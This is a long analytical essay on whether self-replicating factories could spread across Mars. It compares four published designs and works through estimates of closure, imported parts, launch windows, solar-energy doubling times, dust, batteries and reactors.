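### Four designs for self-replicating factories

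Four groups of engineers and scientists have worked out designs in some detail. Only Ellery and Muscatello designed theirs for Mars.

| Design | Seed | Time to double | Imports after the seed lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory, 1980 | 100 tonnes | 1 year | Motors and electronics, by Ellery and Muscatello's account |
| Lackner and Wendt's desert machines, 1995 | A colony of robots of about 20 kg each | 3 to 6 months | Not settled |
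| Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry, 2013 | 7.7 tonnes | About 1 year | Electronics at first, later nothing |
| Ellery and Muscatello's Martian rover, 2020 | 10 tonnes | No figure in years | Nothing |

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the NASA team chose a seed of 100 tonnes partly because that was about the weight of four Apollo lunar landers, a mass NASA could plausibly launch. The figure reflects what rockets could carry as well as what the factory would need. The team planned to search for missing parts and add machines to make them, but each added machine would have parts of its own, so the search would have to be repeated. Proving that nothing was missing would require a complete list of the factory's parts, down to the washers and springs.

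Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt designed machines for deserts on Earth. Small robots would run along electrified ceramic tracks, dig up topsoil, carry it to ovens and build more robots, tracks and solar panels. The ovens would reach 2,300 °C and separate the soil into its ten most common elements. Freitas and Merkle note that the two did not try to show complete closure. Lackner and Wendt gave the composition of the soil, but not of the robots, the furnaces or the plant that would make the chips. The process uses hot hydrogen, which leaks easily and could explode in Earth's air, though this risk would be much smaller on Mars, where the air contains almost no oxygen.

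Discover's *Robot Build Thyself*, a popular account of these machines, describes a colony the size of a football field that doubles every six months and could cover the continent in ten years. Those figures are inconsistent. Ten years allows 20 doublings, which would expand an American football field to about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the size of Delaware. Covering North America would take 32 doublings, or 16 years at that pace. To finish in ten years, the colony would have to double every three to four months, near the fast end of Lackner and Wendt's range.

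Philip Metzger and three colleagues planned to start with cruder machines and improve them over time. According to Tolley (2017), *A Vision to Bootstrap the Solar System Economy*, their seed contains excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar cell maker, 3D printers and robots to assemble the parts. People on Earth would operate the machines remotely at first, which is feasible on the Moon because the signal delay is only 2.5 seconds. Electronics make up 390 of the seed's roughly 7,700 kilograms, so we estimate that closure is about 95% if the first copies import only their electronics.

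The seed's printers together produce 4 kilograms of parts an hour. If they never stopped, they would produce the seed's weight in 80 days, but the plan allows two years for each generation. That leaves time for assembly, repairs and rejected parts, and lets each generation produce more than one copy. According to Tolley, the lunar industry would approach 100,000 tonnes after about 12 years, which implies a doubling time of 10 to 11 months.

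Imports shrink in stages. The second generation receives finished boxes of electronics from Earth, and the third makes its own circuit boards and imports only the chips. The fourth builds machines for printing circuits onto silicon, and the fifth makes chips. Tolley writes that the Moon would need no more shipments after the fourth generation, or eight years. But in the table he reproduces, the machines don't make everything themselves until the sixth generation, after about twelve years.

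Ellery and Muscatello reject this gradual approach. They argue that a machine that imports its motors and electronics avoids the hardest part of the problem and should not count as self-replicating. Their design uses nine elements: iron, nickel, cobalt, tungsten, selenium, silicon, carbon, hydrogen and chlorine. Mars suits it better than the Moon because Martian air supplies carbon and the soil contains plenty of salt. Ellery's lunar design needed sodium and chlorine from Earth, and he considered this an advantage because people could stop the machines by withholding salt, a safeguard they would lose on Mars.

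Ellery and Muscatello's strict standard is the right one in the long run for covering a planet. But the first few doublings need only modest imports, and requiring full closure from the start would rule out the easiest way to begin.

### What engineers have built so far

None of the four factories has been built. Vontiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, set out a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate self-replicating systems, but no space agency has carried it out. A later plan in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* called for a seed of less than 50 tons and doubling times as short as two months. It projected that the first pilot plants could be running by 2000.

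The best-known working attempt at a self-replicating machine is RepRap, a 3D printer that can print its own plastic parts. It cannot make its metal rods, motors, sensors or electronics, and a person has to assemble the copy. Other researchers have built robots that assemble copies of themselves from prefabricated blocks.

Ellery's team has concentrated on motors, because drills, pumps, lathes, rovers and printers all need them. By 2020 it had printed a rotor from plastic filled with iron particles and made flat coils to replace wound wire. Ellery and Muscatello wrote that they had almost demonstrated a fully printed motor, although people still did much of the assembly. As far as their account shows, neither the plastic nor the iron powder came from simulated Martian soil, so the work tested how to shape the parts more than whether they could be made from Martian materials.

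Engineers have also tested some of the chemistry. In the laboratory, they have extracted iron from imitation lunar soil by melting the soil at 1,600 °C and passing a current through it. On Mars, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the air between 2021 and 2023. These experiments show that individual steps work, but nobody has combined them to turn rock into a working machine tool.

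*It's time for a self reproducing machine*, a proposal on LessWrong, describes a 50-kilogram robotic workshop called the Autofac, which would be a small machine shop with a robot in place of the machinist. A reader with experience of automating factories replied that no available AI could do a machinist's routine jobs, such as changing worn cutting tips and clearing tangled metal shavings. AI may soon be able to do these jobs, but the Autofac would still need chips and purified metals from elsewhere.

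### Could Mars make its own chips?

Ellery estimates that a modern chip plant costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 different physical and chemical processes. He considers such a plant "totally infeasible" as part of a self-replicating system. The newest plants cost more and depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. One of these machines weighs well over 100 tonnes, so engineers would have to send it in pieces if each lander could carry only 100 tonnes.

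Ellery's alternative is the vacuum tube, the glass switch that computers used before the transistor. A factory could make tubes from nickel, tungsten, glass and an iron alloy. Tubes also resist radiation, and he cites a BBC transmitter tube that ran for more than 232,000 hours, or about 26 years. His team built a simple circuit of two artificial neurons that steered a small robot around obstacles.

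Vacuum tubes could control motors and pumps, but they could not run the AI that the Mars estimate relies on. Colossus, the British codebreaking computer, had 2,400 tubes, while a modern processor has tens of billions of transistors. If each tube weighed 10 grams and used one watt, both optimistic round numbers, replacing ten billion transistors would take 100,000 tonnes of tubes and 10 gigawatts of power, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors.

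Simple chips seem a better compromise. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, almost as many switches as Colossus, on a piece of silicon smaller than a fingernail. Its features were about 10 micrometres wide, so a plant making similar chips would need much less precise equipment than a modern one. It would still need very pure silicon, clean rooms, dopants and light-sensitive chemicals. Chips from the following two decades could handle most of a factory's routine control, but not advanced AI.

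The Martian factories could therefore make simple chips and import the advanced ones, which are very light. The silicon in a large AI processor weighs only one or two grams, so a single 100-tonne shipment could hold tens of millions of bare processors. Importing them would work well for a small industry but become difficult on a planetary scale. If machines averaging 10 kilograms per square metre covered Mars and each tonne of them needed one gram of advanced chips, they would need roughly a trillion large processors in total, compared with the millions Earth now makes each year.

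Earth's chip industry might also be doubling quickly by then, and the machines might need less computing, since many of them would be solar panels. Otherwise Mars would need its own advanced chip plants, which it could build only once its industry was large enough to support their many specialised suppliers.

### How many landings would the seed take?

The commenter's calculation starts with enough equipment to cover one square mile, or 2.6 million square metres. The equipment's weight depends on how densely the machines are packed. In the table, each ship lands 100 tonnes. The last column shows how many extra doublings are needed if only one ship lands and the machines build the rest of the equipment for the first square mile themselves.

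| Average mass per square metre | Seed covering one square mile | Landings | Extra doublings from one 100-tonne landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 2.6 million tonnes | 26,000 | about 15 |
| 100 kg | 260,000 tonnes | 2,600 | about 11 |
| 10 kg | 26,000 tonnes | 260 | 8 |

The heaviest figure is well below the 1.9 tonnes per square metre at which a car factory would make its own weight in a year. The lightest, 10 kilograms per square metre, is low but not absurd for a thin layer of panels and small machines. Lackner and Wendt's design has about one robot for every 10 square metres, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts the mass of a robot at about 20 kilograms. The robots would therefore account for about 2 kilograms per square metre, leaving 8 for tracks, ovens and panels.

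A 100-tonne seed at 10 kilograms per square metre would cover one hectare. If the machines doubled every year, sending one ship instead of 260 would delay the finish by eight years.

However, a small seed is harder to close, because many of the industries in Binder's tables use machines that don't work well below a certain size. A small blast furnace loses too much heat, and a chip plant needs clean rooms and a long line of equipment even to make one chip. Some processes have smaller substitutes, such as electric furnaces and 3D printers. Still, it would be surprising if 100 tonnes of equipment could make all its own parts, and none of the four designs shows that it could.

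The gradual approach of Metzger and colleagues offers a way around this. Suppose a 100-tonne seed starts with 95% closure and imports the other 5% of each new machine. Growing to 26,000 tonnes, enough to cover a square mile thinly, would take about 1,300 tonnes of imports, or 13 more landings, compared with 260 to ship all 26,000 tonnes. Another ten doublings at the same closure would need 1.3 million tonnes, or more than 13,000 landings. With yearly doubling, there would be ten to fifteen years to raise closure to nearly 100% before shipping became a serious limit.

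### How much would Mars import before machines covered it?

A layer of 10 kilograms per square metre over all of Mars would weigh 1.4 trillion tonnes. Importing even 1 percent of it would mean shipping 14 billion tonnes from Earth.

| Share of the layer that comes from Earth | Total imports | Landings of 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 billion tonnes | 142 million |
| 0.01% | 142 million tonnes | 1.4 million |
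| 0.0001%, or one gram per tonne | 1.4 million tonnes | 14,000 |

At 99% closure, the imports would weigh more than all the cargo the world's merchant ships carry in a year. If Earth could send 1,000 ships in each launch window, delivering them would take about 300,000 years. If imports were only one gram per tonne, the same fleet could deliver them in 14 windows, or about 30 years. A denser layer of 1,000 kilograms per square metre would multiply every figure in the table by 100.

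Most of these imports would have to arrive near the end. Machines that double every year multiply their mass by 4.5 in the 26 months between launch windows. More than three-quarters of the machinery would therefore date from the last 26 months of growth, and its imported parts would have to be on Mars by then. Small amounts of chips and rare materials could be imported, but not motors, bearings or anything else that makes up 0.01% or more of the machines' mass.

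### What a missing part would cost

Launch windows would slow growth even if Earth could supply enough cargo. Suppose that each new factory needs a gearbox from Earth, that the factories keep no spares, and that each ship brings just enough for one doubling. The factories could then double only once every 26 months, however quickly they made everything else. Starting from one square mile, they would take 56 years to cover Mars instead of 26.

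Good planning could avoid most of this delay. If each shipment brought 3.5 gearboxes for every existing factory, the factories could keep doubling yearly until the next ship arrived. Planners on Earth would have to predict more than two years in advance which parts the factories would need, including replacements for worn ones.

Unexpected failures would be more disruptive. If a critical part proved faulty just after a launch window closed, its replacement would wait about 26 months for the next one and then spend six months or more in flight. If an industry that normally doubles every year stopped growing for those 32 months, it would end up at less than a sixth of its planned size. The wait would act like a very long construction lag for every machine that needs the part. Nuclear rockets like those in the scenario would shorten the delay, at a high price. Engineers could also redesign the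 machine to use a part that can already be made on Mars.

Faster-replicating machines would be less able to rely on shipments from Earth. With a doubling time of one week, they would spread from one square mile to all of Mars in six months, so every imported part would have to be there before growth began. The commenter's prediction for technology near the physical limits therefore depends on almost perfect closure as well as speed.

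### Mars transport and planetary protection in late 2026

The estimate of 100 tonnes per landing assumes a vehicle like SpaceX's Starship, which Ellery and Muscatello say is designed to carry 150 tonnes to Mars. The Curiosity and Perseverance rovers, among the heaviest objects landed there, weigh about one tonne each.

Starship reached orbit on its 14th test flight, on 28 September 2026. One of its three main engines shut down after the ship separated from its booster (WAM, *SpaceX's latest Starship engine failure could affect Nasa's Moon mission programme*, 2026, citing Reuters). Controllers let the ship continue to orbit for its first commercial satellite deployment but ended the mission several hours early. Jones (2026) writes in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that the rocket must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars.

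One of them is refuelling in orbit, which Starship needs in order to carry a heavy load to Mars. SpaceX has not yet demonstrated this, according to the Russian-language report *SpaceX готовит высадку на Луну уже в 2027 году* (2026). The company hopes to catch a returning ship with its launch tower for the first time by the end of 2026, and to land on the Moon in late 2027. The lunar work will compete with Mars missions for ships and engineers.

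The next Mars launch window opens in November 2026. In June, Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026) projected that five ships would use it. That now looks very unlikely, because SpaceX has only just reached orbit with Starship and has not shown that it can refuel there. Later windows should open around January 2029, March 2031, May 2033 and July 2035. A ship leaving in the window after those, in September 2037, would probably arrive too late for the scenario, in which factories are spreading across Mars by the end of that year.

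SpaceX or its competitors would therefore have four realistic windows to deliver the seed. Spread evenly, 260 landings would mean 65 ships per window. Assuming a round ten tanker flights to fill each ship's tanks, the companies would have to launch about one rocket a day for years, a large but conceivable increase. A dense seed of 26,000 landings would need about 90 launches a day, which is hard to imagine before automated factories on Earth are building the rockets.

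The launches would also have to comply with rules on contamination. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmfully contaminating other worlds and to supervise their private companies in space. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains guidelines for meeting that duty. The guidelines have long limited ordinary Mars landers to 300,000 bacterial spores on their surfaces, with much stricter limits for places where microbes from Earth might grow. They are not legally binding, but space agencies generally follow them.

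Robots are easier to sterilise than astronauts, and machines made from Martian rock in hot furnaces would carry few microbes from Earth. The main contamination risk would come from the seed and later shipments. Factories that melt ice and keep equipment warm could give any surviving microbes a place to grow, and new factories could then spread them. Machines that covered the planet would reach every place that the strictest limits protect, including any places where Martian life might survive. A government that took the treaty seriously would probably want to search those places before it approved the first self-replicating factory.

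## How fast can solar-powered machines double in Martian sunlight?

Machines that could make all their own parts would still need energy to do it. Martian rock contains plenty of iron, but most of it is combined with oxygen, and separating the two takes a lot of heat or electricity. On Earth, coal and gas supply much of that energy. Mars has no known coal or gas, and almost no oxygen in its air to burn them with. The machines would probably have to run on sunlight, which is weak on Mars, and this limits how fast they can double. The limit depends mainly on how much the machines weigh.

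### From payback time to doubling time

The embodied energy of a material is the energy needed to make a kilogram of it from raw resources. In the fourth part of his series, on solar power, Binder puts it at about 13 megajoules (MJ) for steel, 28 for common plastics and 76 for aluminium. A one-kilowatt heater uses a megajoule in about 17 minutes.

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. In Binder's example, a panel that takes 100 MJ to build and produces 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days.

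The same idea works for a whole landscape of panels and machines. Suppose they average m kilograms per square metre, each kilogram takes e joules to make, and each square metre supplies p watts of usable power. Building another square metre then takes m × e joules, so the payback time is

T = m × e / p

If all the power goes into building more, the covered area A grows according to

dA/dt = A × p / (m × e)

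This is exponential growth at a rate of g = 1/T, so the doubling time is at least

0.693 × m × e / p

The doubling time is shorter than the payback time, as it was for American manufacturing. This doubling time is a minimum because the formula ignores construction lags, wear, and any power the machines use for anything else. Shortening it requires machines that are lighter, take less energy per kilogram to build, or get more power from the same ground; extra robots or better planning cannot do it.

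### How much electricity a square metre of Mars supplies

*Terraforming Mars* (Turyshev, 2026) gives the average sunlight above the Martian air as 589 watts per square metre on a surface facing the Sun. That is about 43% of what Earth receives. Half of Mars is dark at any moment, and sunlight strikes most of the other half at an angle, so the average over the whole planet is 147 watts per square metre. Mars reflects a quarter of this back into space, leaving 110 watts for the air and ground to absorb.

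Panels that turned 20% of this sunlight into electricity would supply 22 watts per square metre. At that rate, Turyshev calculates, a terawatt would require 45,000 square kilometres of panels, about the area of Estonia. He treats this as a minimum, because dust, night-time storage and high latitudes would add to the area. Panels with 22% efficiency, near the low end of what Binder expects from a mass-produced thin panel, would supply 24 watts per square metre.

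An actual design gets much less than 24 watts per square metre. *Seasonal Performance Evaluation of a Hybrid PV-Wind-Battery Power System* (2024) describes a NASA module whose 1,000 square metres of panels should supply 10 kilowatts continuously, or 10 watts per square metre. NASA presumably sized the array for nights and dusty seasons, since astronauts need power every day. Poor cells don't explain the low figure, because space-grade cells are about 29% efficient. Factories could slow down in bad weather and use more of the light in good weather, but 24 still looks optimistic.

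### How heavy can the machines be?

The table gives the shortest possible doubling time for machines with an embodied energy of 50 MJ per kilogram, an assumed round figure between the values for steel and aluminium. The last column gives the time to grow from one square mile to all of Mars.

| Average mass per square metre | Doubling time at 24 watts | Doubling time at 10 watts | 26 doublings at 24 watts |
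|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 17 days | 40 days | 1.2 years |
| 10 kg | 5.5 months | 13 months | 12 years |
| 100 kg | 4.6 years | 11 years | 119 years |
| 1,000 kg | 46 years | 110 years | 1,190 years |

To double every year, the machines can average at most 22 kilograms per square metre on 24 watts, and at most 9 kilograms on 10 watts. The commenter's estimate is therefore possible for a thin layer of panels with scattered machinery, but impossible for factories standing side by side if each depends on the sunlight that falls on it.

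Assuming a lower embodied energy shortens the doubling time of dense factories, but still leaves it far too long. Heavy industrial plant contains a lot of concrete and firebrick, which take little energy to make. One aluminium smelting cell in Binder's appendix weighs about 200 tonnes including its concrete pad, and averages only 13 MJ per kilogram. At that figure, dense factories could double every 12 years.

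Like factories on Earth, Martian factories could draw power from beyond their own roofs, using solar panels on open ground nearby. To double every year, each square mile of dense factory would need about 46 square miles of lightweight solar panels around it. That much room is easy to find while most of the planet is bare, but factories would cover only about 2% of Mars by the time the panels ran out of ground.

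After that, the machines could fill the gaps only slowly, because their power supply would have stopped growing. Adding 1,000 kilograms of machinery to every square metre would use all the planet's solar electricity for 66 years, even if the panels moved onto the factory roofs and nothing wore out. If a tenth of the machinery wore out each year, replacing it would take 158 watts per square metre, more than all the sunlight Mars absorbs. Solar power alone therefore could not build and maintain dense coverage, which would need only about seven more doublings than thin coverage if power were unlimited.

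Lackner and Wendt's desert machines provide a rough check on the formula. Binder expects a good panel at a sunny site on Earth to average 40 watts per square metre. At that power and 10 kilograms per square metre, the shortest doubling time is a little over three months. Lackner and Wendt expected three to six months. On Mars the same machines would take at least five and a half months.

### Yearly doubling on Earth relies on fossil fuels

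Binder's earlier estimates of about a year assumed that industry would keep burning coal, oil and gas. In the fourth part of his series, he compared that economy with one that runs entirely on electricity from today's solar farms. For each industry, he calculated how long it would take to make enough of its product to replace its capital, including the capital its suppliers use. The industry that takes longest limits how fast the whole economy can grow.

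| Industry | Payback time with today's energy mix | Payback time with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Switching to solar power barely affects steelmaking or machine tools, but it lengthens the power industry's payback time nearly twentyfold. A gas-fired power station takes little to build for the power it supplies because most of its energy comes from fuel that took millions of years to form. A solar farm has no fuel, and builders must put in nearly all the energy needed to build and maintain it before it produces any power.

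Using the same input-output tables as before, Binder calculates that the whole economy's maximum growth rate falls from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, which raises the doubling time from about 7 months to 17. In both cases he assumes wartime shifts, robot workers and no offices, and doesn't allow for construction lags. So even on Earth, an industry built with today's technology could not double yearly on solar power. Batteries may slow growth further. A reader of an earlier part objected that four hours of storage was far too little for a reliable solar grid, and Binder agreed.

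The same panels would supply less power on Mars. *Doubling Sunlight for a Human Mars Base With Orbiting Solar Reflectors* (Essunfeld, Takubo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the planet's distance from the Sun doubles the panel area a base needs. Sunlight above Earth's atmosphere is 2.3 times as strong as sunlight above Mars's. If panels make up most of the power industry's capital, its payback time would lengthen from 19 months to between 3.1 and 3.6 years. The economy could then double no faster than once every 2.2 to 2.5 years, and at that rate 26 doublings would take 56 to 65 years.

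Even this estimate is optimistic, because it counts only the power industry. On Earth, a solar economy could grow at 0.64 a year if the power industry were the only limit, but grows at 0.48 when the whole economy is included. A similar gap on Mars would add perhaps ten to twenty years. If factories built with today's technology covered one square mile at the end of 2037, they would probably not cover the planet until after 2100. The commenter's 25 years therefore depends on much lighter solar equipment than industry makes now.

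### Solar panels that last one year

A typical solar farm lasts 25 years, and Binder writes that most of the mass in its panels is there to help them survive decades outdoors. That durability has little value in an economy that doubles every few months, so he designed a solar power system to last one year and made every part as light as he could.

He concentrated on weight because it offers much larger savings than efficiency. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, so energy per kilogram can't fall much. But a layer of material can be a hundred or a thousand times thinner and still do its job.

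His panel is a plastic film that robots would unroll across the ground and fix with steel staples, much as farmers lay plastic mulch. It contains two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light very strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one near-infrared. Each square metre of film, including its staples, weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 MJ to make. At a sunny site on Earth, it would supply an average of 40 watts and generate that much energy in little more than a day.

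The power also has to reach the factories and last through the night. Binder added three kinds of equipment:

- Copper cables carry the current to a converter at the centre of each hectare, which raises the voltage.
- Aluminium lines on steel towers carry it for 1,000 kilometres.
- Iron-air batteries store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron, and release it by letting the iron rust.

The iron-air batteries return only about 55% of the energy they take in, but they need very little energy to build because their main ingredient is ore. The whole system takes 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. The panels account for less than two of those days, the batteries for about two, and cables, converters and transmission lines for most of the rest. By a rough calculation from Binder's figures, the system weighs about 1.4 kilograms per square metre of panel.

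Industry has not yet made any of this at the necessary scale. The best perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, and Binder assumes 25% for a mass-produced panel. The battery's catalyst has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, but it would have to last a year. Binder developed the design with help from Claude and warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. His broader conclusion, that the system would generate the energy used to make it in around ten days, seems fairly safe because that energy is spread over many different parts. Even if he has underestimated the time by a factor of three, the system would need only a month.

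### The energy cost of the factories

The 10.4-day figure includes the energy needed to make the solar equipment, but not the energy needed to build the factories that make it. This extra energy is small in a slow-growing economy but large in one that doubles every few weeks.

Binder's example is an aluminium smelting cell that takes 2,630 gigajoules to build and produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which embodies about 62,000 gigajoules. In 16 days, which Binder calls the breakeven time, the cell produces aluminium that embodies as much energy as the cell does. In an economy growing at a rate g, the average age of a machine is 1/g. If g is 0.05 per day, the average cell is 20 days old, and building it adds 16/20, or 80%, to the energy needed to make the aluminium.

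Some plants take much longer to break even. Binder estimates 78 days for the plant that makes transmission towers and 151 days for the one that makes silicon switches. He multiplied each plant's breakeven time by the number of days its product contributes to the 10.4, then added up the results for all 36 processes. The total, B, is 154 days squared. The payback time including factories is therefore T + B × g, and since the growth rate is one divided by the payback time,

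B × g² + T × g = 1

With T = 10.4 and B = 154, the equation gives a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days.

Multiplying both T and B by 2.3 gives an estimate of the effect of weaker sunlight on Mars. Each piece of equipment takes as much energy to make as before but supplies 2.3 times less power, while the factories' breakeven times stay the same.

| Case | T (days) | B (days squared) | Shortest doubling time |
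|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, ignoring factories | 10.4 | 0 | 7 days |
| Earth, including factories | 10.4 | 154 | 13 days |
| Mars, ignoring factories | 24 | 0 | 17 days |
| Mars, including factories | 24 | 354 | 24 days |

Weaker sunlight alone does not require multiplying everything by 2.3. A transmission line that carries one kilowatt needs the same amount of aluminium on either planet, so only the panels and some of the cables have to be larger. If only the panels were larger, the doubling time on Mars would be about 15 days. Multiplying everything by 2.3 adds nine days, which is a reasonable allowance for the extra equipment Mars would require.

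Construction lags raise Binder's doubling time for Earth from 13 days to 16. With factories that need as much capital as today's, instead of the lighter plants he designed, the doubling time would be 32 days on Earth and, by the same scaling, between seven and eight weeks on Mars. That is still six or seven times faster than the commenter assumed.

However, these are doubling times for the power supply only. Factories would also have to make robots, trucks and chips, which Binder thinks would plausibly be harder to produce quickly because they need longer supply chains and more precise machines. His input-output tables give some idea of how much harder. If energy were free but everything else stayed as it is today, the economy's maximum growth rate would be about 1.5 a year, doubling it in five or six months. Covering Mars from one square mile would then take 12 years, or about 16 with an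 average construction lag of three months.

Light solar equipment would therefore make yearly doubling possible on Mars, even if the rest of industry improved very little. The machines would still have to be spread thinly. To double every seven months on 24 watts per square metre, they could average at most about 13 kilograms per square metre.

### Dust, cold and missing oxygen

Binder designed his system for Earth, and several parts of it would work badly on Mars. The most obvious problem is dust. According to *Seasonal Performance Evaluation of a Hybrid PV-Wind-Battery Power System*, dust can block up to 0.14% more of a panel's area each Martian day. An uncleaned panel could lose about 40% of its light over an Earth year. Gusts of wind sometimes cleaned the panels on NASA's rovers, but operators could not control when this happened.

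Fast growth would largely solve the dust problem, because most panels would be new. If the number of panels doubled every 24 days, their average age would be about five weeks and dust would block less than 5% of the light, compared with about 40% if the number doubled yearly and nobody cleaned them. The slower industry would need cleaning robots or self-cleaning panels. *Combined Airborne Wind and Photovoltaic Energy System for Martian Habitats* (2021) proposes an experimental coating that sheds more than 90% of the dust when the panel tilts, but Binder's film lies flat on the ground.

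Dust storms reduce the sunlight that reaches the surface. They can last for weeks or months, according to NASA's *Mars Surface Power Technology Decision* (2024), and the largest cover the whole planet. Some daylight still gets through, because dust scatters much of the sunlight downwards. *Dust aerosol, clouds, and the atmospheric optical depth record* (2014) covers five Martian years of measurements by two rovers. During one severe storm, direct sunlight fell about a hundredfold, but total light at the surface fell only by a factor of two to three.

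Even so, growth could nearly stop during a storm. Suppose that panels normally supply 24 watts per square metre and the machines use 8 to stay warm and in repair, leaving 16 for growth. If a storm cut the supply by a factor of 2.5, to 9.6 watts, only 1.6 would be left, and growth would be ten times slower. As long as the machines survived, the delay would be no longer than the storm itself, so a three-month storm would hardly matter in a plan that takes decades.

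The more serious danger is that machines freeze and never restart. NASA's solar-powered rover Opportunity stopped working for good when its panels could no longer supply the power it needed. Mars averages about −63 °C, and Binder's batteries contain a water-based electrolyte, so they would need insulation and perhaps heating. Nearly half the energy they store is lost as heat, which would help keep them warm. On warm days, overheating would be the problem, because Binder cools the batteries with air, and Martian air is less than 2% as dense as Earth's and carries away much less heat.

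The batteries would also be short of oxygen. On Earth, the iron rusts by taking oxygen from the air, where oxygen has a pressure of about 21,000 pascals. The entire Martian atmosphere has a pressure of only 610 pascals, by Turyshev's figures, and is almost all carbon dioxide. A battery would need about 83 grams of oxygen to supply one megajoule of electricity. Making that much oxygen from water takes at least 1.2 MJ, based on Turyshev's minimum of 14.8 MJ per kilogram, which is more energy than the battery would supply.

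The battery releases the same oxygen when it charges, so tanks could store it until night. If the tanks weighed three times as much as the oxygen, they would nearly double the energy needed to build each battery. Because batteries are a small part of the whole system, this would add less than two days to the payback time on Earth. Pumps to compress the oxygen would add a little more. Another option is a regenerative fuel cell, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen by day and recombines them at night. NASA's *Solar Power System Evaluated for the Human Exploration of Mars* describes such a system.

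The film would need changes too. Red dust filters out much of the shorter-wavelength light, so engineers would have to adjust the two perovskite layers to keep their currents in balance. Mars has no ozone layer to protect the plastic from ultraviolet light. Radiation would damage the converters' silicon switches over time, though equipment that has to last only a year would probably survive it. The extremely dry air would be an advantage. Nearly a third of the energy used to make Binder's film goes into barriers that keep moisture away from the perovskite, and a Martian version might need much thinner ones.

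Raw materials may be harder to replace. Binder calculated that covering all of Earth's land with his system would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, more than three times the known resources he lists, and 541 million tonnes of iodine, when Earth's reserves are about 6 million. Mars has almost as much surface as Earth has land, so covering it would take similar amounts, and importing them would be impractical. Aluminium could replace most of the copper, though it would add some weight, but iodine is part of the perovskite. Unless Mars has large iodine deposits, factories there would need a different kind of thin solar cell, perhaps one made of silicon. Silicon is abundant but absorbs light less strongly, so it needs a thicker layer.

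None of these problems seems to rule out a thin solar-powered system on Mars. Together they make a doubling time of 24 days look optimistic, but a system ten times slower would still double in eight months.

### Reactors and orbiting mirrors

Nuclear reactors would avoid the dust, the nights and the limit on power per square metre. In 2024, NASA chose fission as the main power source for its first crewed missions to Mars. It concluded that solar power might cost less per unit, but that reactors would save landed mass and keep working through a global dust storm. NASA based its choice mainly on the risk of losing the mission. That risk matters less for factories without a crew, which could pause until the sky cleared.

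Other researchers have been more favourable to solar power. *Photovoltaics-Driven Power Production Can Support Human Exploration on Mars* (2022) found it adequate for a long-lived crewed outpost over much of the planet. According to pv magazine's *Photovoltaics vs nuclear power on Mars* (2022), the researchers concluded that solar cells would greatly reduce the mass a mission had to carry. Both sides considered equipment made on Earth, but a self-replicating industry would have to make its power sources on Mars, and a plastic film should be much easier to make than a reactor.

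A few imported reactors could still be very useful at the start. A 100-tonne seed spread over a hectare would use about 240 kilowatts if it used as much power as solar panels could supply there. NASA expects larger crewed missions to need hundreds of kilowatts, so engineers may develop reactors of the right size anyway. They have little recent experience to build on, because the United States last flew a fission reactor in space in 1965, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Weighing the Future Strategic Options for U.S. Space Nuclear Leadership* (2025). NASA wants a reactor for the Moon ready to launch by the end of 2029, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on lunar and Mars fission power system*. But by early 2026 it had not awarded the second round of contracts, according to Payload's *NASA reaffirms commitment to lunar nuclear power this decade*.

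Reactor fuel would become a problem as the industry grew, because nobody has found uranium ore on Mars. A tonne of ordinary fuel yields about 1.3 million gigajoules of electricity, enough to make 26,000 tonnes of machinery at 50 MJ per kilogram. The first few doublings would therefore need little fuel. But covering Mars with 10 kilograms of machinery per square metre would take about 55 million tonnes of fuel, or 550,000 landings of 100 tonnes each.

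Even with local uranium, reactors might not double as fast as solar panels. Binder writes that solar, fission and fossil power plants could all, in principle, need only days or weeks to generate the energy used to build them. He chose solar because fission needs large plants, which take a long time to build. He expects this problem to be worse for fusion, which he also considers speculative.

Reactors could not make dense coverage practical either. Factories with a mass of 1,000 kilograms per square metre would need about 1,100 watts per square metre to double in a year, nearly twice the intensity of sunlight at the top of the Martian atmosphere. If all that power ended up as heat, the ground would have to reach about 110 °C on average to radiate it away. Some of the energy would stay in the refined metals, but the reactors would release about twice as much waste heat as electricity, so the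 real temperature would probably be higher.

Mirrors in orbit could also increase the power available from the same ground. Essunfeld and colleagues calculate that about 1,400 square kilometres of mirrors could double the sunlight at one Martian base. The mirrors would need 100 to 200 launches of a Starship-class rocket, and would have to weigh only a seventh as much per square metre as solar sails that have already flown. That might be worthwhile for a permanent base, but machines that double every year would soon spread beyond the lit area, and launching the mirrors would take nearly as many rockets as landing a thin seed of one square mile.

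## Why do grass and algae double so quickly, and could machines do the same?

Grass and algae already do much of what the Martian machines would have to do. They run on sunlight, take their carbon from the air, and make all their own parts when they copy themselves. The commenter's figure for their doubling time, a week or less, is correct for seedlings and dilute cultures. But a full pond or pasture, which is a closer match for a planet covered in machines, grows more slowly.

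### How fast do organisms double?

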